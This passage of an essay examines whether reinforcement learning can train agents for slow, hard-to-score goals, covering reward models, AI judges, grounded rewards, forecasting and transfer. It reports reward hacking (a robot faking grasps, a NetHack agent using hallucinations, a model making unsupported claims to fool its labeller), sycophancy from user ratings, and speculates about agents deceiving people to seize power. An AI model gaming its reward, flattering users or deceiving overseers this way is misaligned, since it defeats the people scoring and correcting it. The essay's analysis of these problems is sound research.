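With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most about 0.075. This bound shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action ($n=1$) need not have learned any model.

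The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random and can see which state it is in. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see everything, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The extension also requires that the goals refer to the true state of the world, even if the agent can't tell whether it has reached them. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it may succeed without knowing the underlying world.

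Markets and politics violate the other assumptions. A bankrupt firm can't return to its starting point, and people change their behaviour when they learn of a new strategy. An agent can also satisfy the error bound and still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about rare events such as financial crises. Richens and colleagues suspect that more realistic environments would make the limits on agents stricter, but they have not proved it.

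Even where it applies, the theorem only partly supports the charge of circularity. It means that training can't produce a good general planner without also producing a good predictive model of the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. But the theorem doesn't require anyone to have the model before training starts. The agent could learn it during training, from records, forecasts or its own experience.

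Sony improved its robot Ace and the simulator used to train it in stages. Training in a rough simulator made the robot good enough to play elite players. Sony used those matches to improve the simulator, which then helped to produce a robot that could beat professionals. The simulator never had to be as good as the final player. A developer could try the same with agents that run firms, but each stage would need results from real firms. Richens and colleagues likewise expect that, where nobody can learn an adequate model in advance, agents will have to learn partly during use, and only as fast as the world responds. For Ace that meant a few months of matches, but with a firm it may take years to find out that the simulator was wrong.

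## What can score work that no program can check?

Without a reliable simulator of firms, an agent learning to run a firm can be scored in two other ways. Someone can judge its work, or its developers can put the work into practice and measure what happens. Other fields have the same problem. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of the real use of language models is open-ended, such as writing stories, giving advice or explaining things. No program can look up the right answer to such requests.

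### How a judgement becomes a number

The simplest judge is a person who reads two answers and picks the better one. People can't do this for millions of attempts, so developers collect a limited number of choices and train a reward model on them. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

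If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, or 88% of the time if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score a new answer in a fraction of a second. Its scores are least reliable for answers unlike any that people compared, and RL tends to produce such answers.

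A rubric is a written list of criteria. For medical advice, one criterion might be whether the answer lists all the side effects of a suggested treatment. An AI judge is a language model that receives the task, the answer and usually a rubric, and either returns a score between 0 and 1 or picks the better of two answers. DiDi's booking agent learned from such a judge. With a rubric, developers don't have to collect thousands of human choices in every new field, but someone has to know which criteria to include.

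### Why judging can be easier than doing

Many people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. A model writing a good story has to find it among an enormous number of possible texts, while a judge only has to compare texts that already exist. Motwani and colleagues propose a way to measure this difference. Let $G$ be the average quality of a model's single attempts, and let $V_N$ be the average quality of the attempt the same model picks as the best of $N$. The model has a *generation-verification gap* if $V_N - G > 0$ for some $N$.

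In a test for this gap, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote several stories for each prompt and compared every pair to pick the best. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then judged the picked stories against single attempts. The picked stories won more than half the time, even when the small models had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

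This suggests that a model could improve by training on its own judgements, but the obvious way to do this failed. Motwani and colleagues first trained a model using marks that an AI judge gave each story under a fixed rubric. The marks rose almost to the maximum, but when GPT-5.2 compared the stories with the original model's, it found no consistent improvement. When the team trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

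Their own method changes the reward before the decline begins. The model writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion. A story's score is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Every 100 steps, the team adds a new criterion, which receives half of the weight, while the older ones share the other half. If a story wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion and an average of three on the older ones, its reward is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac37\approx 0.64$. Comparisons remain informative even when every story would get nearly full marks, because the frozen model still has to choose the better story in each pair.

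The table compares versions of the training. The health results come from HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The last column covers only criteria that several medical professionals had confirmed.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Fiction: wins against the original model | Health: rise in score | Health, confirmed criteria: rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, marks | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
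| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing rubric, marks | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Comparisons produced most of the gain in fiction, and the growing rubric produced most of the gain in health. Motwani and colleagues say this is because a judge can check for a list of side effects fairly objectively but can't easily mark a clear plot consistently. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Training also continued to help beyond 1,000 steps, while the fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred.

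This is good evidence that a model can improve at work no program can check, without new human examples or a stronger teacher. But the trained model still won only 40% of its comparisons with the larger, untrained Qwen3-8B, up from 12%, so using the larger model would have been better. The result also depends on the scoring method. In another writing test, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average mark than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

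### Where the advantage ends

A reader can judge a story from its text, whereas the quality of a business plan depends mostly on how other people will respond to it. Judging a plan may still be easier than inventing one, but a judge, like a simulator, needs much of the ability that training was supposed to create.

Human judges also disagree with each other, and they run out of time and expertise. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which experts on creative writing reached a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yang and colleagues write that evaluation gets more expensive as a model's work gets longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors once the work reaches the limit of what experts can do.

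For long tasks, Motwani and colleagues propose training an agent one stage at a time. A research agent would first learn to gather sources, with a judge comparing the collections, then to combine them, and finally to write the report. They haven't tested this yet, but it should make credit assignment easier because the judge scores each stage separately. The method only works if the judge can tell how good each stage is when it ends, which isn't always possible. For example, a company can look excellent after its first year because it has spent all its money on growth.

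### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them reward hacks. In one of the clearest, a robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human judgements.

The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked closer to a successful grasp, and a reward function was fitted to those choices. The camera showed the scene from only one side. When the claw was between the camera and the object, it seemed to be holding the object, so the robot learned to put the claw there.

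The robot learned to hover because hovering is easier to discover by chance than gripping. Suppose that, early on, the claw hovers in front of the object in one attempt in ten but grips it in only one in a thousand. Both look the same on the screen, so both earn the same reward, and RL reinforces hovering a hundred times as often as gripping. Once the robot hovers in every attempt, every attempt earns the same high reward, so nothing pushes it to learn to grip. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

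Reward hacking can also lead to misaligned behaviour, but even a harmless hack limits what an agent can learn from training, as with the robot that got a perfect score but couldn't pick anything up.

Every kind of judge in the previous sections has failed in a similar way:

- **A reward model.** A team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that a reward model rated as positive. The model learned to steer its stories into a wedding party, whatever the beginning. In at least one case it broke off the story and started a new one about a wedding.
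- **An AI judge.** One system wrote programming puzzles, and a second model labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began to add comments claiming that a simple script needed advanced skills, and the labelling model repeated the claims. The researchers solved this by showing it only the code.
- **A safety classifier.** A program searched for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers. It found strange prompts that confused the classifier into calling safe answers unsafe. Replacing the classifier's scores with comparisons made the search more resistant to this, which fits Motwani and colleagues' results.

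Programs that check the outcome can fail too. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The program recorded a success in 40% of the agent's games, but in most of those the agent never left the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. If a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program counted it as the Oracle. Earlier agents had never discovered this trick, and the researchers suspect theirs did because it explored better. A more capable agent may therefore need a better scoring system.

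Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common reward hacking is. The researchers in these cases usually noticed the hacking and repaired the score, which is a reason to see it as a recurring problem in RL rather than proof that RL can't work. But they noticed because the failure was obvious to anyone who looked at the behaviour, as it is when a detective story ends in a wedding party. It would be harder to spot the flaw in a business strategy that impresses every judge and bankrupts the firm three years later.

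### The case for learning from consequences

Developers can avoid relying on a judge's opinion by rewarding actual outcomes. Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind make the most ambitious claim for this approach in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, because even a simple goal requires many abilities in a rich environment. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles would have to recognise and handle them. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machines and eventually build a corporation. They also conjecture that powerful RL agents would in practice acquire such abilities in a complex enough world.

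*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a guard may patrol a ring of rooms in either direction, as long as he doesn't keep turning back. If always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise both earn the most possible reward, then in each room a step either way must be equally good. Pacing back and forth between two rooms then earns just as much, even though the task forbids it. This example is easy to fix by letting the reward also depend on the guard's previous step, so the theorem is more a warning about writing rewards than an obstacle to powerful agents.

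*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to reducing every goal to one number. A firm that cares about both profit and safety would have to decide in advance how much profit a given gain in safety is worth. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation fails to explain observed behaviour and has succeeded only in a limited class of applications. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat argues that models would show no intelligence without the assumptions their designers build in. His objection is partly outdated for language models, because pretraining now supplies much of what designers used to build in, but this also means that their abilities did not come from reward alone.

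*Reward is enough* concedes the two points that matter most to the sceptic's argument. It offers no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and it states that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. A pebble-collecting agent would never found a successful corporation if it got no reward until it had done so. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from its observations as well as its rewards, and can estimate future reward before it arrives. That is a reasonable research programme, but the hypothesis could be true whether it takes us ten years or ten thousand to train such an agent.

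### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both worked on that paper, made a more practical proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn from long streams of interaction with the world and to receive *grounded* rewards, which measure the effects of the agents' actions. A person can give a grounded reward by baking a cake and reporting whether it tasted good, whereas an expert who rates the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it.

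Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, for example, its 37th move broke the conventions of Go so badly that players thought the operator might have made a mistake, as Silver recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. Experts who scored moves one by one would probably have marked it down. AlphaGo could still learn to play such moves because its self-play training rewarded winning.

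Grounded signals seem abundant. Silver and Sutton list profit, sales, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate, among many others. If a user asked for help with fitness, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The network would then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

Some signals are poor measures of the work they are meant to score, though. Silver and Sutton suggest that a science agent could be rewarded according to measurements of carbon dioxide. But the world's carbon dioxide level next year will be practically the same whatever one agent proposes, so the measurement would be almost useless for scoring the proposal. Profit, which depends partly on luck, has a milder form of this problem. Their main example of learning from experience, the mathematics program AlphaProof,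 avoids the problem because a formal proof system could check every proof. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton also admit that some experience, such as drug trials, can't be hurried, which may slow down AI self-improvement.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticises the choice of rewards. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help if the agent can pressure the user into saying they are satisfied. He argues that a clever way of choosing among a hundred signals is useless if maximising any of them has bad results.

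Byrnes still agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents learning from experience will acquire superhuman abilities, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make their goals match ours. A reader of his post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities. The grasping robot partly supports this, since it stopped learning once it had found its trick. But some hacks require great skill. For example, bribing an examiner without being caught is harder than passing many Spanish exams, so an agent may still learn a lot about people from a bad reward.

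### Forecasts that reality scores

Real-world events provide a reward that is hard to fake. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used them to train Qwen3-32B, the same model that DiDi turned into a booking agent, in *Future-as-Label*. They took news articles published before a certain date and generated yes-or-no questions about events in politics, economics and business over the following days or weeks. The model in training was given only the earlier articles, and a second model used later news to determine the answers.

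For each of 5,120 questions, the model made four forecasts and received a log score for each. Training with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, then made the reasoning behind the higher-scoring forecasts more likely. An overconfident forecast can score best on a single event, but honest probabilities score best over many events.

The team tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179, beating the 0.211 scored by Qwen3-235B, a model seven times as large that did not have this training. Training also reduced the model's average calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 22 to 10 percentage points.

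The 27% improvement is less impressive because the model started out weak. Before training, its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. Still, it acquired real skill from about five thousand questions with noisy answers.

Turtel and colleagues also didn't have to wait for the events, which had already happened. The events came after the model's pretraining data ended, so that data didn't include the results. This works because a forecast doesn't change the events it predicts. Developers can reuse past events for new forecasters as often as they like, but not for a planner, because its actions would have changed what happened.

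### Users, laboratories and persuasion

Software companies can collect reactions from users at enormous scale. The programming editor Cursor suggests edits while someone types. In September 2025, the company described how it trains the model behind these suggestions with RL. In its example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the average reward is

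$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The system handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a version and collect data for the next update within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This is RL on real consequences, with more episodes in a day than AlphaZero played in all its chess training. But the reward depends only on whether a programmer pressed a key, so it would be the same for code that causes a failure six months later. Rewards based on people's reactions can also favour pleasing people over helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and later said that an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

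Laboratories take longer to score work, but physical measurements aren't biased toward pleasing anyone. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% by designing experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. GPT-5 learned while working, by using the results of one round to plan the next, and not through RL on its weights. The same kind of laboratory could supply rewards for training.

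Measurements can still miss what the experimenter wanted. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm configured real electronic circuits to produce a steady oscillation. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without oscillating properly. It had become a radio, and the signals it picked up from nearby computers were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to score well. In a more recent experiment, an RL controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The reward measured the plasma but not the wear on the machine, and the method put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team never to use it again.

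Persuasion is the case closest to the social skills a powerful planner would need. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political claim before and after discussing it with a model. The researchers trained a reward model on such conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. A chatbot could then write several replies and send the one with the highest predicted effect. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate, as one would expect when the score measures changes of opinion rather than accuracy.

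These experiments are strong evidence that feedback on human behaviour can be obtained. A conversation takes minutes, and a company could pay for a hundred thousand of them. It's much less clear that such conversations teach a model to win an election, because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, no opponent answered its arguments, and the score came from a questionnaire rather than a vote.

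### Comparing the sources

The costs and yearly totals in this table are rough estimates for a large AI company.

| Source of the score | Delay | Cost per score | Scores in a year | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Minutes to hours | $1 to $100 | Up to millions | Moderate, through work that only looks good |
| Reward model | Under a second | Far below a cent | Billions | High |
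| AI judge with a rubric | Seconds | About a cent | Hundreds of millions | High with fixed marks, lower with comparisons and changing criteria |
| Resolved forecasts | Days to weeks, or none for past events | Cents | Up to millions | Low, unless the forecaster can influence the event |
| Users' reactions | Seconds to days | Almost nothing | Billions | High, through pleasing the user |
| Robotic laboratory | Hours to weeks | $1 to $1,000 | Tens of thousands to millions | Low to moderate, through whatever the instruments miss |
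| Measured changes of opinion | Minutes | A few dollars | Hundreds of thousands | Moderate, through false claims |
| Results of real firms | A year or more | The cost of running a firm | Thousands at most | Moderate, through accounting tricks or short-term profit |

The cheap and plentiful scores in the table mostly measure whether a human or automated judge rates the work highly. Forecast scores are the main exception, which makes them unusually valuable, but they reward predicting events rather than causing them. Scores that measure large consequences are slow and expensive to obtain.

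None of these sources covers goals whose results come late, occur rarely and depend on people who adapt. Examples are building a company over ten years, ending a war, reforming a country's health system and seizing power in a country. Parts of such projects have good feedback. An agent building a company could learn from tests of its code, reactions to its products and measurements of how well its sales pitches work. But nothing in the table scores the decisions that connect these parts, such as when to abandon a product or which partner to trust.

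The best way around this may be to combine two of the sources. Developers could train a forecaster on events that have already been resolved, have it estimate how likely each of an agent's plans is to succeed, and use those estimates as the reward. The reward would then come from a forecaster with a record of accurate predictions. But the forecaster would have learned from events that it didn't influence, and training would push the agent toward plans that the forecaster overrates. Developers would have to carry out some of the plans to find those errors, and for the slowest goals they would again get only a few results a year.

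Secret plans are even harder to learn by trial and error. If a plan to seize power depends on secrecy, a failed attempt will alert the people the agent has to deceive, so it can't simply try again. The agent could practise parts of the plan elsewhere, such as by lying in games or breaking into test computers, but it would have to carry out the whole plan with skills learned on other tasks.

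## Must an agent be trained on a task to do it well?

*Transfer* is improvement on tasks that an agent did not train on, caused by training on others. An agent with a single chance to carry out a secret plan would depend entirely on transfer, and one running a firm would depend on it for every decision that nobody can score in time. If skills transfer well enough, the sceptic's first premise is wrong.

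### Ord's hypothesis

Toby Ord's best guess is that RL greatly improves a model in the areas it trains on but improves it little elsewhere, because each attempt provides so little information. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents. DeepMind hoped that an agent could use what it had learned from one Atari game to learn the next, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. The company ended up with a general method for producing specialized agents, such as a Go program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

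Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model about many subjects at once. A developer who wanted a model to write good essays also got one that knew about fashion and Ming dynasty politics, because the training text covered those too. A better score in one area was therefore a sign of improvement in many others, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL makes up more of training. When he wrote in October 2025, the most impressive results of RL on language models were in competition mathematics and software engineering, which companies had chosen to train on.

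If Ord is right, a company would have to build training tasks for every skill it wanted, including skills that get almost no feedback in the real world. But the Atari agents started from random weights, so what they learned from one game could help with another only where the two games were alike. A language model starts RL with some knowledge of nearly every subject, and RL in one subject might improve how it uses its knowledge of the others. SIMA 2, for example, could do many tasks in Minecraft without having trained on that game. Several experiments from 2026 measure this kind of transfer in agents that do office work or write software.

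### From coding to harder coding

The programming study by Mehta and colleagues, which trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks, mainly tested transfer. They compared the model's results on six outside benchmarks before and after RL. No training task came from a benchmark, and the team did not tune the training on any of the six. In the table, a *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

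| Benchmark | Main difference from the training tasks | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | None in format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, with internet access | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | As above, in a revised version | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds that take hours, and a new harness | 5.0% | 25.0% |

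All six scores rose, including those on four benchmarks that came out after the team had collected its training tasks. If RL had made no difference, a combined improvement this large would happen less than one time in a thousand.

The most interesting result for long plans is on SWE-Marathon, which gives an agent up to ten hours to build a complete system. Experts estimate that some of these systems would take a person 400 hours. The training tasks included nothing comparable. Successes rose from 1 to 5 in 20 tasks, but this is weak evidence by itself. If six successes were split at random between two groups of 20 tasks, the second group would get at least five about 9% of the time.

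The team compared the model's attempts before and after RL on tasks it solved only after training, to find out what it had learned. One task had 20 requirements. The original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, which made it fail 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. Another task was to write a program to decompress files, with no working program to compare it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make its own test files and check that its program restored the originals. It had not trained on any tasks about compression.

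Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned "a way of finishing work". It had become better at following the whole specification, testing what the user had asked for, and not breaking what already worked. The median number of steps it needed on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

This is good evidence that RL can transfer to harder and longer tasks within computing. The evidence doesn't extend to negotiation or strategy, because every benchmark consists of coding or other command-line work. The team also works for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from the finding that a small set of expert-written tasks has broad effects.

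### Habits carry over between fields

Ord's hypothesis is about fields that training leaves out, so the best test is to leave some out on purpose. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, did this with an agent that works by typing commands. They sorted about 3,500 training tasks into eight fields. After supervised learning, they trained the agent with RL on tasks from either all eight fields or only two, debugging and systems. They then tested each version on about 300 other tasks.

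| Field | Before RL | RL on two fields | RL on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (always trained) | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| Systems (always trained) | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Building software | 34.4% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Graphs | 28.1% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Numerical work | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
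| All tasks | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

RL on two fields produced nearly four fifths of the improvement that came from RL on all eight, with less than a quarter of the training tasks. Scores rose by an average of 17 points in the six fields left out of training and 14 points in the two included. The results for individual fields are noisy because each had so few test tasks, but the overall pattern is the opposite of what happened with the Atari games.

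To see what had changed, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label each attempt for 60 low-level skills, such as installing a package or running a set of tests. Skills that were rare before RL mostly stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together still did. But the agent now used different combinations of skills for a given task. The skills used in an attempt barely predicted whether it would succeed. The agent's habits, such as how often it repeated itself, predicted success much better. A statistical model based on these habits could tell a successful attempt from a failed one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

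Some of these habits may result from success rather than cause it. When the team rewarded the agent for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but didn't solve more tasks. Penalising repetition did help.

The agent also needed a broad set of skills before RL began. Yao and colleagues gave two models the same number of supervised training examples, but one model's examples covered a wider range of skills. The two models scored about the same before RL, but the one with broader skills did much better afterwards. In another experiment, a model with narrow skills was trained on tasks with unreliable scoring and partial credit. Its scores rose on similar tasks but fell on outside benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to satisfy some of the checks and then stop. So RL can produce the narrowness that Ord describes, but doesn't always do so.

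A second study from Surge AI tested transfer between less similar tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 tasks that involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks was about software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more solved tasks out of 731. Luck in individual attempts would produce a difference this large about one time in a hundred.

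The office-trained model also worked differently on code. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% before the training, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Its approach to office work changed too. When asked for the rate at which clicks led to visits to a shop's page, the original model divided the wrong way round and reported rates above 100%, while the trained model first worked out the order of events.

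We can't credit RL alone with this result. Before RL, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up habits that Kimi had learned from code. The team also did only one full training run, so we don't know how much the gain would vary between runs.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

All of these agents trained on tasks that a program could score, and all the reported tests on code had program-checked answers too. The sceptic is more interested in whether training on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on checkable and open-ended tasks, using the same RL algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each version of a small model. The versions differed only in their prompts, which were either mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests, and in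 the source of the reward, which was either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
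| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Training with the answer checker kept a small lead only on the hardest competition problems. Mathematics training also raised both chat scores, but they stayed far below the scores from chat training. Even an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored about the same on chat as the model trained only on mathematics.

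The rewards may explain this. An answer checker scores only the final answer, so it doesn't reward the model for explaining well or noticing what the user needs. A reward model scores the whole response, and Yin and colleagues suspect that it also penalises bad reasoning to some extent. The table shows that the reward model was not enough by itself, since it made little difference on mathematics problems, where the quality of a response depends mainly on whether it is right.

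This is evidence against the idea that companies can train a model on mathematics and code and get good judgement without training for it, because transfer was weaker from mathematics and code to chat than the other way round. But the experiment used small models, and another language model scored the chat responses, so the chat scores may partly reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. Writing a good chat reply is also very different from making a good plan for a firm, which a reward model can't judge from the text alone.

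Across these experiments, RL transferred habits more than knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that RL often makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. Habits like testing an assumption before relying on it would also be valuable in a firm, but the agent would still have to learn what its customers will pay and whether a supplier is lying, either from pretraining or while running the firm.

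### Learning while working

An agent can learn during use if its developer keeps updating its weights, or if it keeps notes and earlier observations in its *context*, the text that the model reads before it acts. GPT-5 learned through its context when it used the results of each round of protein experiments to plan the next.

Ordinary RL does little to make an agent good at learning new tasks. It treats every task as separate, so exploring in a way that would help only with the next task earns no reward. *Meta-reinforcement learning* changes this by combining several tasks or attempts in the same unfamiliar setting into one episode. An agent that spends the first attempt finding out how things work can then earn more reward on later ones, so training reinforces a strategy for learning. RL², an early version from 2016, used a network whose internal state carried over from one attempt to the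 next.

In 2023 DeepMind applied the idea on a large scale with an agent called AdA. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world on an enormous variety of computer-generated tasks, with several tries at each. On new tasks, with its weights fixed, AdA experimented with the objects around it, worked out the hidden rules and improved over a handful of tries, about as quickly as people did.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, applied the approach to language models. In their simplest environment, the agent has to cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into a hole. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D without being told which direction each letter means, and the meanings change from one environment to another. The agent gets four tasks in each environment. After each task, it writes itself a note that it can read during the next one.

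The algorithm scores each part of the sequence by the average reward from that point on. Suppose that in one attempt the agent fails the first task but discovers what the letters mean, then succeeds at the next three. Its first task scores 0.75. In another attempt, the agent succeeds at the first task by luck, writes a useless note, fails the next two tasks and succeeds at the last, so its first task scores 0.5. The failed first task scores above the average of the two, so training makes that behaviour more likely. The notes are scored in the same way, with the useful note from the first attempt getting 1 and the useless one getting a third.

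With this training, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task in an environment, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The first-task rate couldn't rise much further, because an agent that starts with holes on three sides and doesn't know the controls will usually fall into one on its first move. The gap between the two rates grew from 10 points to 31, so the model had become better at learning from experience as well as at the game.

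This lets the agent use observations that a pass-or-fail reward leaves out. The four letters can be arranged in 24 ways, so learning the right arrangement provides 4.6 bits of information. The agent can get all of it from one failed task by watching where it moves, while the failure itself provides at most one bit.

A capable model doesn't automatically learn from experience. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on finding cheap routes across a grid with hidden costs. Before training, it did worse on later tasks than on the first, apparently because its own notes and the partly revealed map confused it. After training in this and two other simulated fields, it learned from experience about as well as Qwen3.8-Max, a newer frontier model, though both ran with little or no written reasoning.

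The crucial question is whether an agent that has learned to explore one kind of environment can explore a very different kind, and there is little evidence that it can. After training only on the frozen lake, the smaller model also improved at a game about combining elements and at simulated computer tasks. But it did no better on later computer tasks than on earlier ones, possibly because the tasks had little to do with each other. Chen and colleagues caution that they don't know what caused the improvement.

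Learning in a market is also much harder than learning in the frozen lake game. In the game, the letters keep their meaning for the whole sequence, and the agent finds out within a few moves whether its guess was right. In a market, competitors change their behaviour, and a wrong belief about customers can go uncorrected for a year. Chen and colleagues leave changing environments and longer sequences to future work. To train an agent directly to learn from running firms, developers would need many sequences of firms, so they would again face the shortage that the sceptic raised.

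### The argument from human beings

People master tasks that evolution never trained them on. Evolution favoured those who survived and raised children in small groups, yet people now do calculus and design chips, which nobody did for nearly all of human history. A person can also succeed at a task they have never practised. Jeff Bezos had never founded a company before Amazon, so he can't have learned to do it from thousands of scored attempts.

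This is a strong argument against the claim that a learner needs many scored examples of each activity. Evolution's feedback was also very poor by RL standards. A life produces one result, which depends heavily on luck and doesn't show which actions mattered. Evolution still produced brains that learn quickly. In meta-reinforcement learning terms, evolution did the training, and each life is an episode in an unfamiliar environment.

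People also get feedback from their own judgement. A founder can reject a hundred pricing schemes in an afternoon because she can imagine how customers would react to each. If an AI system could judge which ideas are promising as well as she can, it wouldn't have to wait a year to learn from each one.

The sceptic can reply that this sense comes from years of feedback. By the time Bezos founded Amazon at 30, he had worked in technology and finance for years and had been learning all his life how people respond to what he did. Most of that feedback came within seconds.

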